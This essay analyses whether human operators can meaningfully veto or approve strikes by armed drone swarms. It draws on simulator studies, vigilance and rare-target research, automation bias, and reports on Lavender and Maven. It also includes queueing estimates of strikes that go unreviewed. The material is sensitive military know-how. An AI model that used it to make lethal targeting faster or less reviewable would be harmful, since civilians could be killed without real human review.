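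The idea is promising, but there is little evidence for it so far. Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN only in simulation, with 20 clues and seven types of lost person. They report that it behaved as expected, but they give no error rates. They also show that its language model can be unreliable. When they asked it twice whether a blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist with a red one, they got one yes and one no.

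Speed is another problem. Each stage that used the language model, GPT-4o, took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages together would take at least two and a half minutes. A newer model may well be faster, but it would have to be much faster to fit a 30-second window.

The most serious weakness is that a drone that is confident but wrong won't query the operator, so the ordinary announcement is the operator's only chance to notice the mistake. A filter that shows the operator only low-confidence engagements has the same weakness.

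### Larger fleets and narrow links

Operators find it harder to follow individual drones as a fleet grows. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, had six experienced pilots supervise simulated building inspections through a headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of the site. The researchers tested the pilots' awareness by pausing the simulation, hiding the display and asking questions. The average score for awareness of the drones' status was 0.86 out of 1 with 5 drones, 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. But the score for naming the buildings where drones were working rose from 0.65 with 5 drones to 0.80 with 15.

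Six pilots are too few for precise conclusions, and inspecting a building differs from attacking a truck. But if operators of armed swarms also follow the overall picture and lose track of individual drones, each announcement has to include its own context, because the operator won't remember what that drone was doing a minute ago. Two of the pilots wanted to group the drones, for example by building. Grouping announcements would also save time, but one decision would then cover several strikes.

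Another approach is to show less until something goes wrong. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display for fighter pilots who manage several drones. It shows a few percentages for the whole plan and icons that are normally grey but turn yellow or red when something deviates, with further detail on request. Ernst and colleagues have yet to evaluate it with pilots.

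Icons that turn red only when the software detects a problem seem a sensible way to supervise a mission, but a poor model for a veto. If the software has mistaken a bus for a military truck, every icon may stay grey. The announcement therefore has to show the picture of the target from the start, without a click.

Sending that picture may be difficult. Suppose a drone records a five-second clip at two megabits a second, but jamming has cut the link to one. The clip takes 10 seconds to arrive, a third of the window. A still picture of 100 kilobytes would arrive in under a second, but it wouldn't show whether a bus is approaching. Live video from all 30 drones would need 60 megabits a second, and nobody could watch it all. Xu and colleagues' interface streams video only from the drone that the pilot has selected.

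Compression can also remove detail the operator needs. If a picture covers 100 metres of road and is 1,920 pixels wide, a tube 15 centimetres across takes up about three pixels. At a width of 640 pixels it takes up one, and the operator could not tell a rocket tube from an irrigation pipe, however long the review time. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment, crowd workers made 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the video, and 10 of those comments were on the recording with the imaginary person.

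## Experiments on consent and timed veto

Even a clear announcement helps only if the operator acts on it in time. The most direct evidence on whether operators do comes from MAUVE, a drone simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cummings and Mitchell used it to compare a timed veto with three arrangements in which the operator fired the weapons himself. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment at greater length.

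### The MAUVE experiment

Twelve people took part, nine of them air force officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes. The researchers put three people in each of four groups:

| Group | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (level 1) | The schedule as a table of times | The operator |
| Passive (level 2) | The schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
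| Active (level 4) | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and delays suggested | The operator |
| Exception (level 6) | The timeline, with veto boxes beside it | The computer, unless the operator vetoed |

In the exception group, a veto box appeared before arming and again before firing, so the operator had two chances to stop each strike. Each box showed the target's name, the action and a countdown of up to 30 seconds.

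Operators probably had up to 30 real seconds on the countdown, rather than 7.5, even though the simulation ran about four times faster than real time. Mitchell and colleagues shortened the mission by making the aircraft fly faster, which reduced the gaps between strikes, but the clock seems to have run normally. They took a screenshot roughly every two minutes, and in their sample session the mission clock advances by 22 minutes over 11 such intervals. Neither account settles how long the countdown lasted in real time.

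Each person completed a quiet session with 7 unexpected events, such as new threats, new targets and breakdowns, and a busy session with 13. In the busy session, two or three events sometimes came within a minute. Now and then a message withdrew a target from the list. The message appeared in red in a chat window, with an alert sound. If an aircraft destroyed the target anyway, the researchers counted an error.

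These errors differ from most of the wrongful strikes a veto is meant to catch. A message told the operators which target to spare, and they had to connect the message with the right aircraft and act before the weapon fired. They did not have to tell a farm truck from a military one. The experiment therefore tests whether people react in time, but hardly tests whether they recognise a mistake from a picture.

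### Wrongly destroyed targets

Operators wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. According to the researchers' test, a difference that large would arise about 3% of the time if workload had no effect.

That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the busy session gave operators more chances to err, with nominally three withdrawn targets to the quiet session's two. If operators were equally likely to err on every withdrawn target, and errors were independent, at least seven of the eight errors would still fall in the busy sessions about 11% of the time. Busy operators very plausibly make more mistakes, but eight errors are too few to estimate how many more.

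The manual group made the most errors, followed by the exception group, and the passive and active groups tied for the fewest. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.878). Cummings and Mitchell still discuss the pattern as a possible sign of automation bias, but each group had only three people, so one distracted person could have produced much of it.

A result like this doesn't show that the four arrangements are equally safe either. Suppose that operators with a veto really let through 20% of withdrawn targets, and operators who fire by hand let through 10%. Researchers would need about 200 withdrawn targets per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each participant met about five, so each group would need about 40 people, and MAUVE had three per group.

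Operators in the manual group had to press one button to arm and another to fire, yet they struck more withdrawn targets than any other group. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators had settled into an automatic routine of scanning the screens and were too busy maintaining it, or that the order to spare a target came too late. Either way, requiring a person to act before each strike doesn't guarantee that the person has thought about it.

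### Good scores and rare errors

In the busy session, the exception group had the highest average performance score, though it was significantly ahead only of the active group. Its aircraft also spent the least time waiting for attention. A commander who looked only at these results would probably choose management by exception.

But the score depends on the penalty for a wrongful strike. In MAUVE, destroying a withdrawn target lost 45 points and destroying an average target on the list earned 45, so one correct strike cancelled out one wrongful strike. Few people would accept that as a way to judge attacks on buses, though it may be reasonable for scoring a simulation. Cummings and Mitchell themselves conclude that management by exception may not be feasible where a mistaken action, such as the release of a weapon, has very serious consequences, and they recommend it more readily for reconnaissance.

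It is also unclear how much attention the automation freed. The exception group took about as long as the manual group to answer questions in the chat window, and longer than the other two groups. The average response time across all groups was 37, presumably in seconds, which is longer than the veto window. The questions had low priority and some were hard, so this average doesn't estimate how fast people can veto, but it shows how long a message can wait when an operator has other work.

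Cummings and Mitchell report that the exception group understood the current situation best, though it was no better at predicting what would happen next. The finding about understanding is shaky, because the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.084) and two accounts disagree about how understanding was measured. Cummings and Mitchell cite answers to the chat questions. Mitchell and colleagues report the same statistical results but say they dropped those answers as unreliable and used observers' ratings instead.

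### How operators used the veto

The operators in the exception group correctly cancelled an attack 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of these. In the other eight, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the problem and weren't just clicking on boxes. Another possible reason is that an operator who read the message early could remove the target before any box appeared. Under either explanation, operators might do worse with a swarm that offered only the timed veto.

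The exception group made no more errors than the manual group, so it made at most four of the eight. With 13 successes and at most four failures, the operators stopped at least three quarters of the wrongful strikes. This is the experiment's closest estimate of an effective veto probability, but it is rough and comes from three people and an unusually easy kind of error.

The load was also modest. Nineteen targets with two boxes each come to 38 boxes in 30 minutes, or about 1.3 a minute, which is less than half the rate in the running example. The operators had other work, such as rerouting aircraft around threats, but there were only four aircraft, and each one's timeline stayed in view.

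Under pressure, some participants stopped supervising every aircraft. One left an aircraft circling over a target for more than seven minutes while he managed others. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators who temporarily focused on fewer aircraft did better than those who tried to keep up with all four. This habit is sensible if a neglected aircraft does nothing, but under management by exception it would allow wrongful strikes, because a neglected aircraft attacks when its countdown ends.

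### Comparisons with consent

Cummings and Mitchell liken their active level to management by consent, and the active group had the worst score in the busy session. But the computer in that group proposed delays to spread out the operator's work, not strikes for approval, and the operator still fired every weapon himself. The score therefore doesn't show that consent to strikes performs badly. Cummings and Mitchell left out level 5, the usual form of consent, because they thought it too similar to the levels they included.

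The active group seems to have done badly because highlighting busy periods led operators to keep rearranging the schedule. Under the simulator's formula, a delay request sent a minute before the deadline had only about a one in eight chance of approval. Operators often kept requesting delays until the last moment anyway, and neglected other aircraft. This is a good reason to be careful about displaying predictions, but it doesn't justify avoiding an approval button.

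The cleanest comparison in MAUVE is between the passive and exception groups, which had the same timeline and differed mainly in who fired. The exception group made more errors, which is slight evidence against the veto, but each group had only three people.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared consent and exception more directly in a 2002 experiment with up to four simulated aircraft. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), operators had to find targets and did clearly better with consent than with exception or manual control. When Ruff and other colleagues returned to the question in 2004, consent had no advantage, according to Cummings and Mitchell.

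These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks were different. MAUVE rewarded operators for firing on schedule, which a computer does well. A task that requires people to find targets gives them more chances to correct the machine. The machine's reliability also matters. In MAUVE, the computer followed its schedule correctly and went wrong only when the orders changed, so approving each strike would usually have added work without catching an error.

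Whether consent or exception scores higher can depend on how reliable the machine is and how heavily wrongful strikes are penalized. Suppose, as an invented example, that under consent the swarm misses 10% of lawful targets because the operator approves too slowly, and 20% of wrongful strikes get through. Under exception, it misses no lawful targets, but 40% of wrongful strikes get through. If a wrongful strike cancels out one lawful strike, as in MAUVE, exception scores higher unless more than a third of the machine's proposals are wrongful. If a wrongful strike counts ten times as much, consent scores higher once about 5% are wrongful. Researchers who weight wrongful strikes differently could therefore recommend opposite schemes after watching the same operators.

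Management by consent can also fail. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter studied airline pilots in a simulator whose automation proposed actions that conflicted with the pilots' goals or instructions. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the actions go ahead.

### Automation bias

Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the exception group trusted the computer to handle weapons and didn't check its actions against the latest orders. This would be automation bias, and it fits the group's otherwise good grasp of the situation. But the manual group, which had no automatic firing to trust, made even more errors. Overload could explain the errors in both groups, so MAUVE alone is weak evidence for automation bias.

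In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Cummings examined people who redirected simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight with help from a computer. They tended to accept the computer's recommendation even when it was wrong. They had to make a decision themselves, so the bias doesn't depend on a default that lets the machine go ahead.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on a judgement closer to the one a veto requires. Participants decided whether ambiguous images showed enemy combatants or civilians, then made simulated decisions about whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed. Its disagreement was random and so gave no information about the image, but participants often reversed their identifications and their decisions. It made no difference whether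 the robot was physically present or on a screen, and a more humanlike appearance increased trust only modestly. Making the machine look less human is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Participants in these experiments formed their own opinion before they heard the robot's. In a veto window, the operator sees the label "military truck" before he looks at the picture, so he may never form an independent opinion. That could make the bias worse, although Holbrook and colleagues didn't test this. One remedy would be to show the picture a few seconds before the label, but this would use up part of the window.

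In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, people who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This is weak evidence that a veto would work, because people can distrust a machine's moral judgement and still trust it to identify targets. They may also be less sceptical than they say they are when they have only seconds to decide.

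How much people check a machine also seems to depend on their recent experience with it. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of US Air Force experiments in which participants assigned tasks to simulated drones and planned their routes. In one experiment, participants took longer with more automation because they were checking an aid that made mistakes. In another, they missed a routing error after a run of highly automated trials had gone well. A swarm that is nearly always right could therefore make its operator worse at catching its few mistakes.

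### Mixing consent and exception

Ruff and Calhoun's experiments also bear on the idea that a commander could require consent in towns and use management by exception in open desert. Participants allocated tasks to drones and then planned routes. They finished both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. Ruff and Calhoun suspect that people lost track of which mode applied. With an armed swarm, an operator might let a doubtful attack go ahead because he wrongly believes the swarm will wait for his consent.

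A system could instead switch modes by itself when the operator falls behind. Ruff and Calhoun describe one that raised the level of automation for analysing images when participants performed badly. Participants did better with it than with a fixed level. But in a later experiment with 24 people, switching in response to performance did no significantly better than switching at set times, so the benefit may have come from the change itself keeping people alert.

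This kind of switching would be dangerous in an armed swarm. When the operator fell behind, the system would move from consent to exception to relieve him, and strikes would start to go ahead without review just when he was least able to review them. A safer design would respond to overload by slowing the announcements or holding fire.

If operators could choose the level of automation, their personalities would affect the choice. In another of these experiments, participants could choose how much automation to use for images. Highly extraverted people chose a level at which they had to respond only if they wanted to veto the computer's recommendation, while less extraverted people chose one that required their consent. The experiments were small and did not involve weapons, but a commander would presumably not want the rules for a strike to depend on how extraverted the operator is.

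### One person and a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the largest human trial in this group and concludes that one person can. The trial was part of OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. In November 2021, at a mock town on Fort Campbell, one person at a time used a virtual reality headset to direct swarms of up to 139 aerial robots, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated ones.

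Adams and colleagues estimated the operator's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of the 12,181 estimates, 3.2% counted as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. That seems low for such a large swarm.

The person in charge mostly launched plans prepared in advance and assigned group tasks, such as surveying a building. He didn't have to review every action a robot took. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives, and the robots looked up what each tag meant, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred object was a rocket tube. This doesn't show that one person could veto the strikes of 100 robots.

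Adams and colleagues also didn't measure visual workload, which matters most for a veto, because the headset had no eye tracker. They filled in an average value from a model of a different task, so their workload estimates can't show when someone had too much to look at, the most likely bottleneck for an operator who reviews pictures. Both people in the trial had helped to develop the system and had used it for years.

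Adams and colleagues write that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", which is consistent with the 3.2% figure if most of the episodes were short. Even brief overloads can matter, because they can outlast a veto window.

The operator's task for each drone matters more than the number of drones. Porat and colleagues concluded from their simulator studies that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control at most three. Supervising meant monitoring the drones' technical health, while controlling meant managing the mission and the payload, such as a camera. When the researchers added warnings for abnormal readings, operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, but such warnings don't reveal a mistaken target. Judging a target is closer to managing a payload, so the limit of three is probably the better guide for a veto.

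### Untested windows, crews and stakes

MAUVE used one maximum window length and four aircraft, so its results can't show what would happen with a 10-second window or with 30 drones. An experiment would have to vary the window length and the number of drones together, since a window that works at one announcement a minute may be too short at three.

The participants also had only between 90 minutes and two hours of training, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with more highly trained people. More training could improve the results, for example by teaching operators to check the orders before every strike, but it could also make them faster and less careful.

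A laboratory also can't easily reproduce the stakes. The best performer in MAUVE won $50. A real operator might look harder at each picture because a mistake could kill people, but he might also hesitate to veto because sparing a rocket launcher could get people on his own side killed. The stronger pressure is hard to predict and may well differ between a quiet patrol and a unit under fire.

A good test would also take many hours of operator time. Suppose researchers want to know whether lengthening the window from 15 to 30 seconds raises the effective veto probability from 0.6 to 0.75. They would need about 150 wrongful announcements for each window length. If one announcement in 50 is wrongful, as in the earlier example, that means 7,500 announcements per window length, or about 42 hours at three a minute. They could save time by making one announcement in five wrongful, but operators who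 expect frequent errors would probably look for them harder than operators on a real mission.

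## Why operators rarely object, and what a low veto rate shows

On a real mission, nearly every announcement may be correct. If one in 50 is wrongful, the operator in the running example has reason to object only about once every 17 minutes. So an operator may rarely object because the swarm is usually right. But people also stay silent when they should object, and psychologists have studied several of the reasons for decades, mostly in tasks without weapons.

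### Long watches

In the Second World War, British airmen who searched for submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they watched, despite good training and strong reasons to pay attention. The psychologist Norman Mackworth later reproduced the problem in a laboratory with a simulated radar display. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this loss the vigilance decrement.

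A more recent experiment looks much more like a veto task. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, had 21 students watch dots move towards an object in the middle of a screen. Some dots turned aside by themselves, and the students had to press a button only when a dot failed to turn. When 6% of the relevant dots failed to turn, misses rose from 40% in the first two minutes to 76% at the end of about half an hour. When half of the dots failed to turn, misses fell from 29% to about 17%. General tiredness can't explain these opposite trends.

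The 76% figure doesn't carry over to a veto. The students had little more than a second to follow each dot before it should have turned, and in the 6% condition each two-minute block gave them only two chances to catch an error. The relevant dots came every three or four seconds, while the swarm's announcements come every 20 seconds on average. According to the National Research Council chapter, performance usually declines more steeply when events come faster. Results with complex displays are mixed. In one study, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

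Researchers also disagree about whether people become worse at seeing targets over time or less willing to report doubtful ones, a dispute that Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace back to the 1960s in *The vigilance decrement*. Some early researchers thought that willingness mattered more when events came slowly. If so, a tired operator might still notice that a truck looks odd but want more evidence before he objects. A third possibility is that he has stopped looking at the screen, which is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data.

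Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. A commander would therefore do better to relieve the operator every half hour than to tell him to stay alert, though this requires a second operator.

### Rare errors

People miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked participants to find tools among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with baggage images, mammograms and driving hazards.

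Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in their daily work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the regular caseload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible.

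The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful when they believed the patients were real. If rarity had the same effect on an operator, he would recognise 70% of errors instead of 88%. The earlier example of an effective veto probability of 0.6 also used a recognition rate of 70%.

One kind of error can also be much rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose most of a swarm's errors involve targeting farm trucks, and a crew trying to surrender appears once in a thousand announcements. The operator could be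 good at catching the farm trucks and still miss the surrender.

We can expect a smaller effect with a veto for two reasons. First, the announcement points to the object, so the operator doesn't have to search the whole picture for it. Second, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some misses come from a habit of pressing the "absent" key too quickly. An operator with a veto presses nothing when an announcement is sound, so he can't make that mistake, but he is also never forced to decide.

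Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets more often. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the letter was rare. The answers were self-reports, and searching for letters is duller than judging strikes, so operators might pay closer attention to an armed swarm, at least at first.

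### The default and the clock

People tend to accept whatever happens if they do nothing, and in a veto window that is the strike. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed. Of those who were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. Of those who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

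The third group's answers were close to those of the opt-out group, which means that the opt-out default changed little and the opt-in default held people back. So the existence of a default doesn't prove that it explains an operator's silence. To test whether it does, researchers could give one group a veto and make another press either "strike" or "stop" for the same announcements. If both groups stopped the same strikes, the default would not explain the first group's silence.

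Organ donation is also a matter of preference, and many people have probably never thought about it, whereas an operator has a picture in front of him and training in how to read it. The default probably affects him most when he is unsure, because he may then take the countdown as a recommendation from people who know the system better than he does.

Hurry also makes people less likely to step in. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk in another building. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who were late, which was only one of ten students.

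Unlike the students, an operator has a duty to look and doesn't have to be anywhere else. But the next announcement competes for his attention much as the talk competed for theirs. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's study are a closer comparison, because checking the automation was part of their job. Extra time doesn't fully solve the problem, however. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed to remove the rare-target effect, including making people wait before they could answer.

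### Three operators with the same veto rate

A commander whose operator vetoed 1% of last month's announcements cannot conclude from that figure that the swarm is 99% accurate or that the operator was inattentive.

Let p be the share of announcements that are wrongful, h the chance that the operator vetoes a wrongful one, and f the chance that he vetoes a sound one. Then:

veto rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

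If the commander counts only vetoes that actually stop a strike, h is the effective veto probability. In the running example, with 180 announcements an hour, three very different operators have the same veto rate:

| Operator | p | h | f | Veto rate | Wrongful strikes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error of an accurate swarm | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% | 0 |
| Misses nine in ten errors of a poor swarm | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 16.2 |
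| Vetoes a poor swarm's strikes at random | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17.8 |

All three stop 1.8 strikes an hour on average. A change in the veto rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 2% to 1%, a software update may have halved the number of errors, or the operator may have got used to agreeing.

The veto rate becomes informative once somebody has independently estimated p, the share of announced strikes that are wrongful. Vetoes of wrongful strikes can't outnumber all vetoes, so h, the share of wrongful strikes that the operator stops, can't exceed the veto rate divided by p. If investigators find that 10% of announced strikes are wrongful, a veto rate of 1% means that the operator stopped at most one wrongful strike in ten. If they find that 1% are wrongful, the same veto rate is consistent both with an operator who vetoes only the wrongful strikes and misses none, and with one who vetoes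 at random. The swarm's own confidence scores are not an independent estimate, because they come from the same classifier that makes the errors.

### Telling them apart

The most direct evidence comes from inserted tests, the planted errors described earlier. They look like all the other announcements, but no drone acts on them. An operator who misses 5% of these errors has about a 5% chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95^60 = 0.046). If he catches 60 in a row, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that he misses no more than about 5%. With one miss in 60, that limit rises to about 8%. To lower it to 1%, he would have to catch about 300 in a row.

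A bad operator is much easier to detect, because one who catches one error in ten would fail at least one of the first two tests 99% of the time.

These limits hold only for the conditions of the test and for errors like the inserted ones. If an operator catches 60 farm trucks on quiet mornings, the commander still knows little about how the operator handles a surrendering crew during an attack. Testers would need a separate set of 60 for busy periods. At one test for every 50 real announcements, each set would take 3,000 real announcements, or about 17 hours in the running example.

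Timing also helps show whether the operator reviewed the announcements. An operator who doesn't object doesn't click anything, so the software has to log when he opened each announcement and when he moved on. If a proper review takes 10 seconds and he usually moved on after two, he can't have reviewed most of them properly. A longer look doesn't prove that he did, because his mind may have been wandering. Dewis and colleagues found that people took longer to report that a target was absent when their minds were wandering.

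Designers should also record objections that come too late. Suppose an operator vetoes two strikes in an hour and tries to veto six more after their windows have closed. He recognises problems, but he needs more time or fewer announcements. If he makes no late objections, lack of time may not be limiting him, though he may also have learned that late objections achieve nothing.

Finally, investigators can review strikes that went ahead. About 9% of the strikes that the second operator in the table let through were wrongful, so a random sample of 100 would contain about nine wrongful strikes. A sample of the first operator's strikes would contain none. But investigators may not be able to reach a burned-out truck, or to tell what it was carrying. If they have only the picture and label that the operator had, they may well repeat his mistake. They would need other evidence, such as pictures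 from before the attack or accounts from people who were there.

### The case against inserted tests

Some people will object that nobody should put false targets into a live weapon system, because a fault could turn a test into an attack, or another unit could see the false target and fire at it. The radiology experiment had a similar problem, since a false cancer could have led to treatment. Evans and colleagues gave the inserted cases fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from any official result. A radiologist who tried to file a final report of an abnormality then learned that the case was a test. A swarm would need an equally firm barrier, and if its designers can't build one, the tests should be run only in exercises.

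Tests also take up time that a real announcement may need. One test for every 50 announcements adds only about 2% to the operator's work, but a badly timed test could still lead to a death. If testers avoid the busiest minutes, they learn nothing about how the veto works when it is most likely to fail. Exercises with realistic peaks in workload seem the better way to test it under those conditions.

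The ethical objection is that tests deceive the operator. Evans and colleagues had approval from a hospital ethics board, and the radiologists agreed in advance to take part without knowing which cases were false. Operators could likewise be told that there will be tests, but not which cases are false. But a soldier is less free to refuse than a hospital doctor, and he might suspect that his commander will use the results against him. Airport screeners already work under such a system, called Threat Image Projection, which adds false weapons to the images of real bags. According to Becker and colleagues, American screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take remedial training.

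Fear of failing could also distort the results, because an operator who vetoes everything passes every test. Testers should therefore also insert valid announcements and count how many the operator vetoes. Half of the inserted mammograms were normal for this reason, and the radiologists wrongly reported 20% of those as abnormal in the clinic.

Tests also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched for two rare letters, and the researchers inserted one letter as a test four times as often as the other. Detection of the more frequent test letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The tests apparently made people expect the frequent letter and look for things that resembled it.

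If the tests continue permanently, this effect is welcome, because the operator actually catches more errors. If they stop after the evaluation, he will probably catch fewer. The tests may also help little with errors that nobody thought to include. Testers could draw on past wrongful strikes, but the swarm will still make new kinds of mistakes.

Adding a second reviewer is another way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each mammogram. A commander with a second operator might prefer to have both review every announcement, but he would still need tests, or something like them, to know how many errors the pair let through.

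### Approval in wartime

The best-known reports of nominal review in war concern approval, not a timed veto.

*‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on software of that name that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man, and that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

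The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to see whether it met the legal definition and the army's own rules. The officers' account is detailed, and several of them agreed on the main points, but outsiders can't check either version against the army's records.

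If the officers are right, the check could stop the bombing of a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not of a man with no connection to any armed group. For such men, h would be close to zero. The 20-second check was twice as long as the review in the running example, so a rule that only set a minimum review time would not have helped these men.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives a similar account from the United States, drawn from Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's reporting on Maven, the US military's main targeting software. An army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one soldier's story, reported second-hand, and his clicks don't show how many of the targets were wrong. The military maintains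 that commanders always make the final decision.

Manson also says Maven went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds day and night, after the military added large language models. Many people share the work, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spends on a target, but review would have to grow fivefold to stay equally thorough. Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command used Maven with the language model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

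On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on this speed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said AI can shape the decisions that lead to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the last one. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She said that AI had cut decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person deciding often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine.

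Oliverio's account of the testimony gives no rejection rates or miss rates, so it is better evidence of what informed critics fear than of how often review fails. Applying it to a veto window also requires an inference. If people come to approve targets by habit when they have to click each time, they seem unlikely to look more closely when they don't have to click at all. But a person who no longer has to approve every sound strike might save his attention for the doubtful ones. Mysyshyn doubted whether someone supervising several AI systems at once can recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it does harm.

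## Many announcements at once

Suppose the swarm in the running example finds a parked convoy and sends 12 announcements in the same second. Each review takes 10 seconds and each window lasts 30, so the operator can finish only three reviews by the time the windows close. The other nine strikes go ahead without review, however alert he is. He would need a two-minute window to review all 12.

Announcements may also arrive one at a time, at irregular intervals. The operator is then sometimes idle and sometimes falls behind, so calculating how many strikes he misses takes more arithmetic.

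### A queue with a time limit

We can treat the operator as a clerk and the announcements as customers who leave if they wait too long. *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service* (Barrer, 1957), written at the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group in Washington, studies queues in which every customer is willing to wait the same fixed time. *Queueing Theory with Reneging* (Bocquet, 2005), written for Australia's defence research organisation, reviews later work. One of its examples is a missile that escapes if the defenders don't intercept it while it crosses their area.

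The share of announcements that go unreviewed depends on two things. One is the load, r, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean review time. The other is how long an announcement can wait compared with how long a review takes. If s is the mean review time, the longest useful wait, w, is the window minus s. In the running example w is 20 seconds. For a single operator, Bocquet's formula reduces to this:

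E = exp(−(1 − r) × w / s)

unreviewed share = (1 − r) × r × E / (1 − r² × E)

When r is exactly 1, the unreviewed share is 1 / (2 + w / s).

The formula rests on four assumptions. Announcements arrive at random and independently of each other. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The operator takes the oldest announcement first and never pauses while one is waiting. A review that starts by the latest useful moment counts as in time, even if it runs past the end of the window.

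With 30 drones, r is 0.5 and w / s is 2. E is then exp(−1), or 0.37, and the unreviewed share is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.37 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.37), or about 10%. For larger swarms and a longer window, the results are:

| Drones | Load | Unreviewed, 30-second window | Unreviewed strikes an hour, 30-second window | Unreviewed, 60-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 10% | 18 | 2% |
| 60 | 1 | 25% | 90 | 14% |
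| 120 | 2 | 52% | 373 | 50% |

A swarm of 120 drones sends four times as many announcements as a swarm of 30, but about 20 times as many of its strikes go unreviewed.

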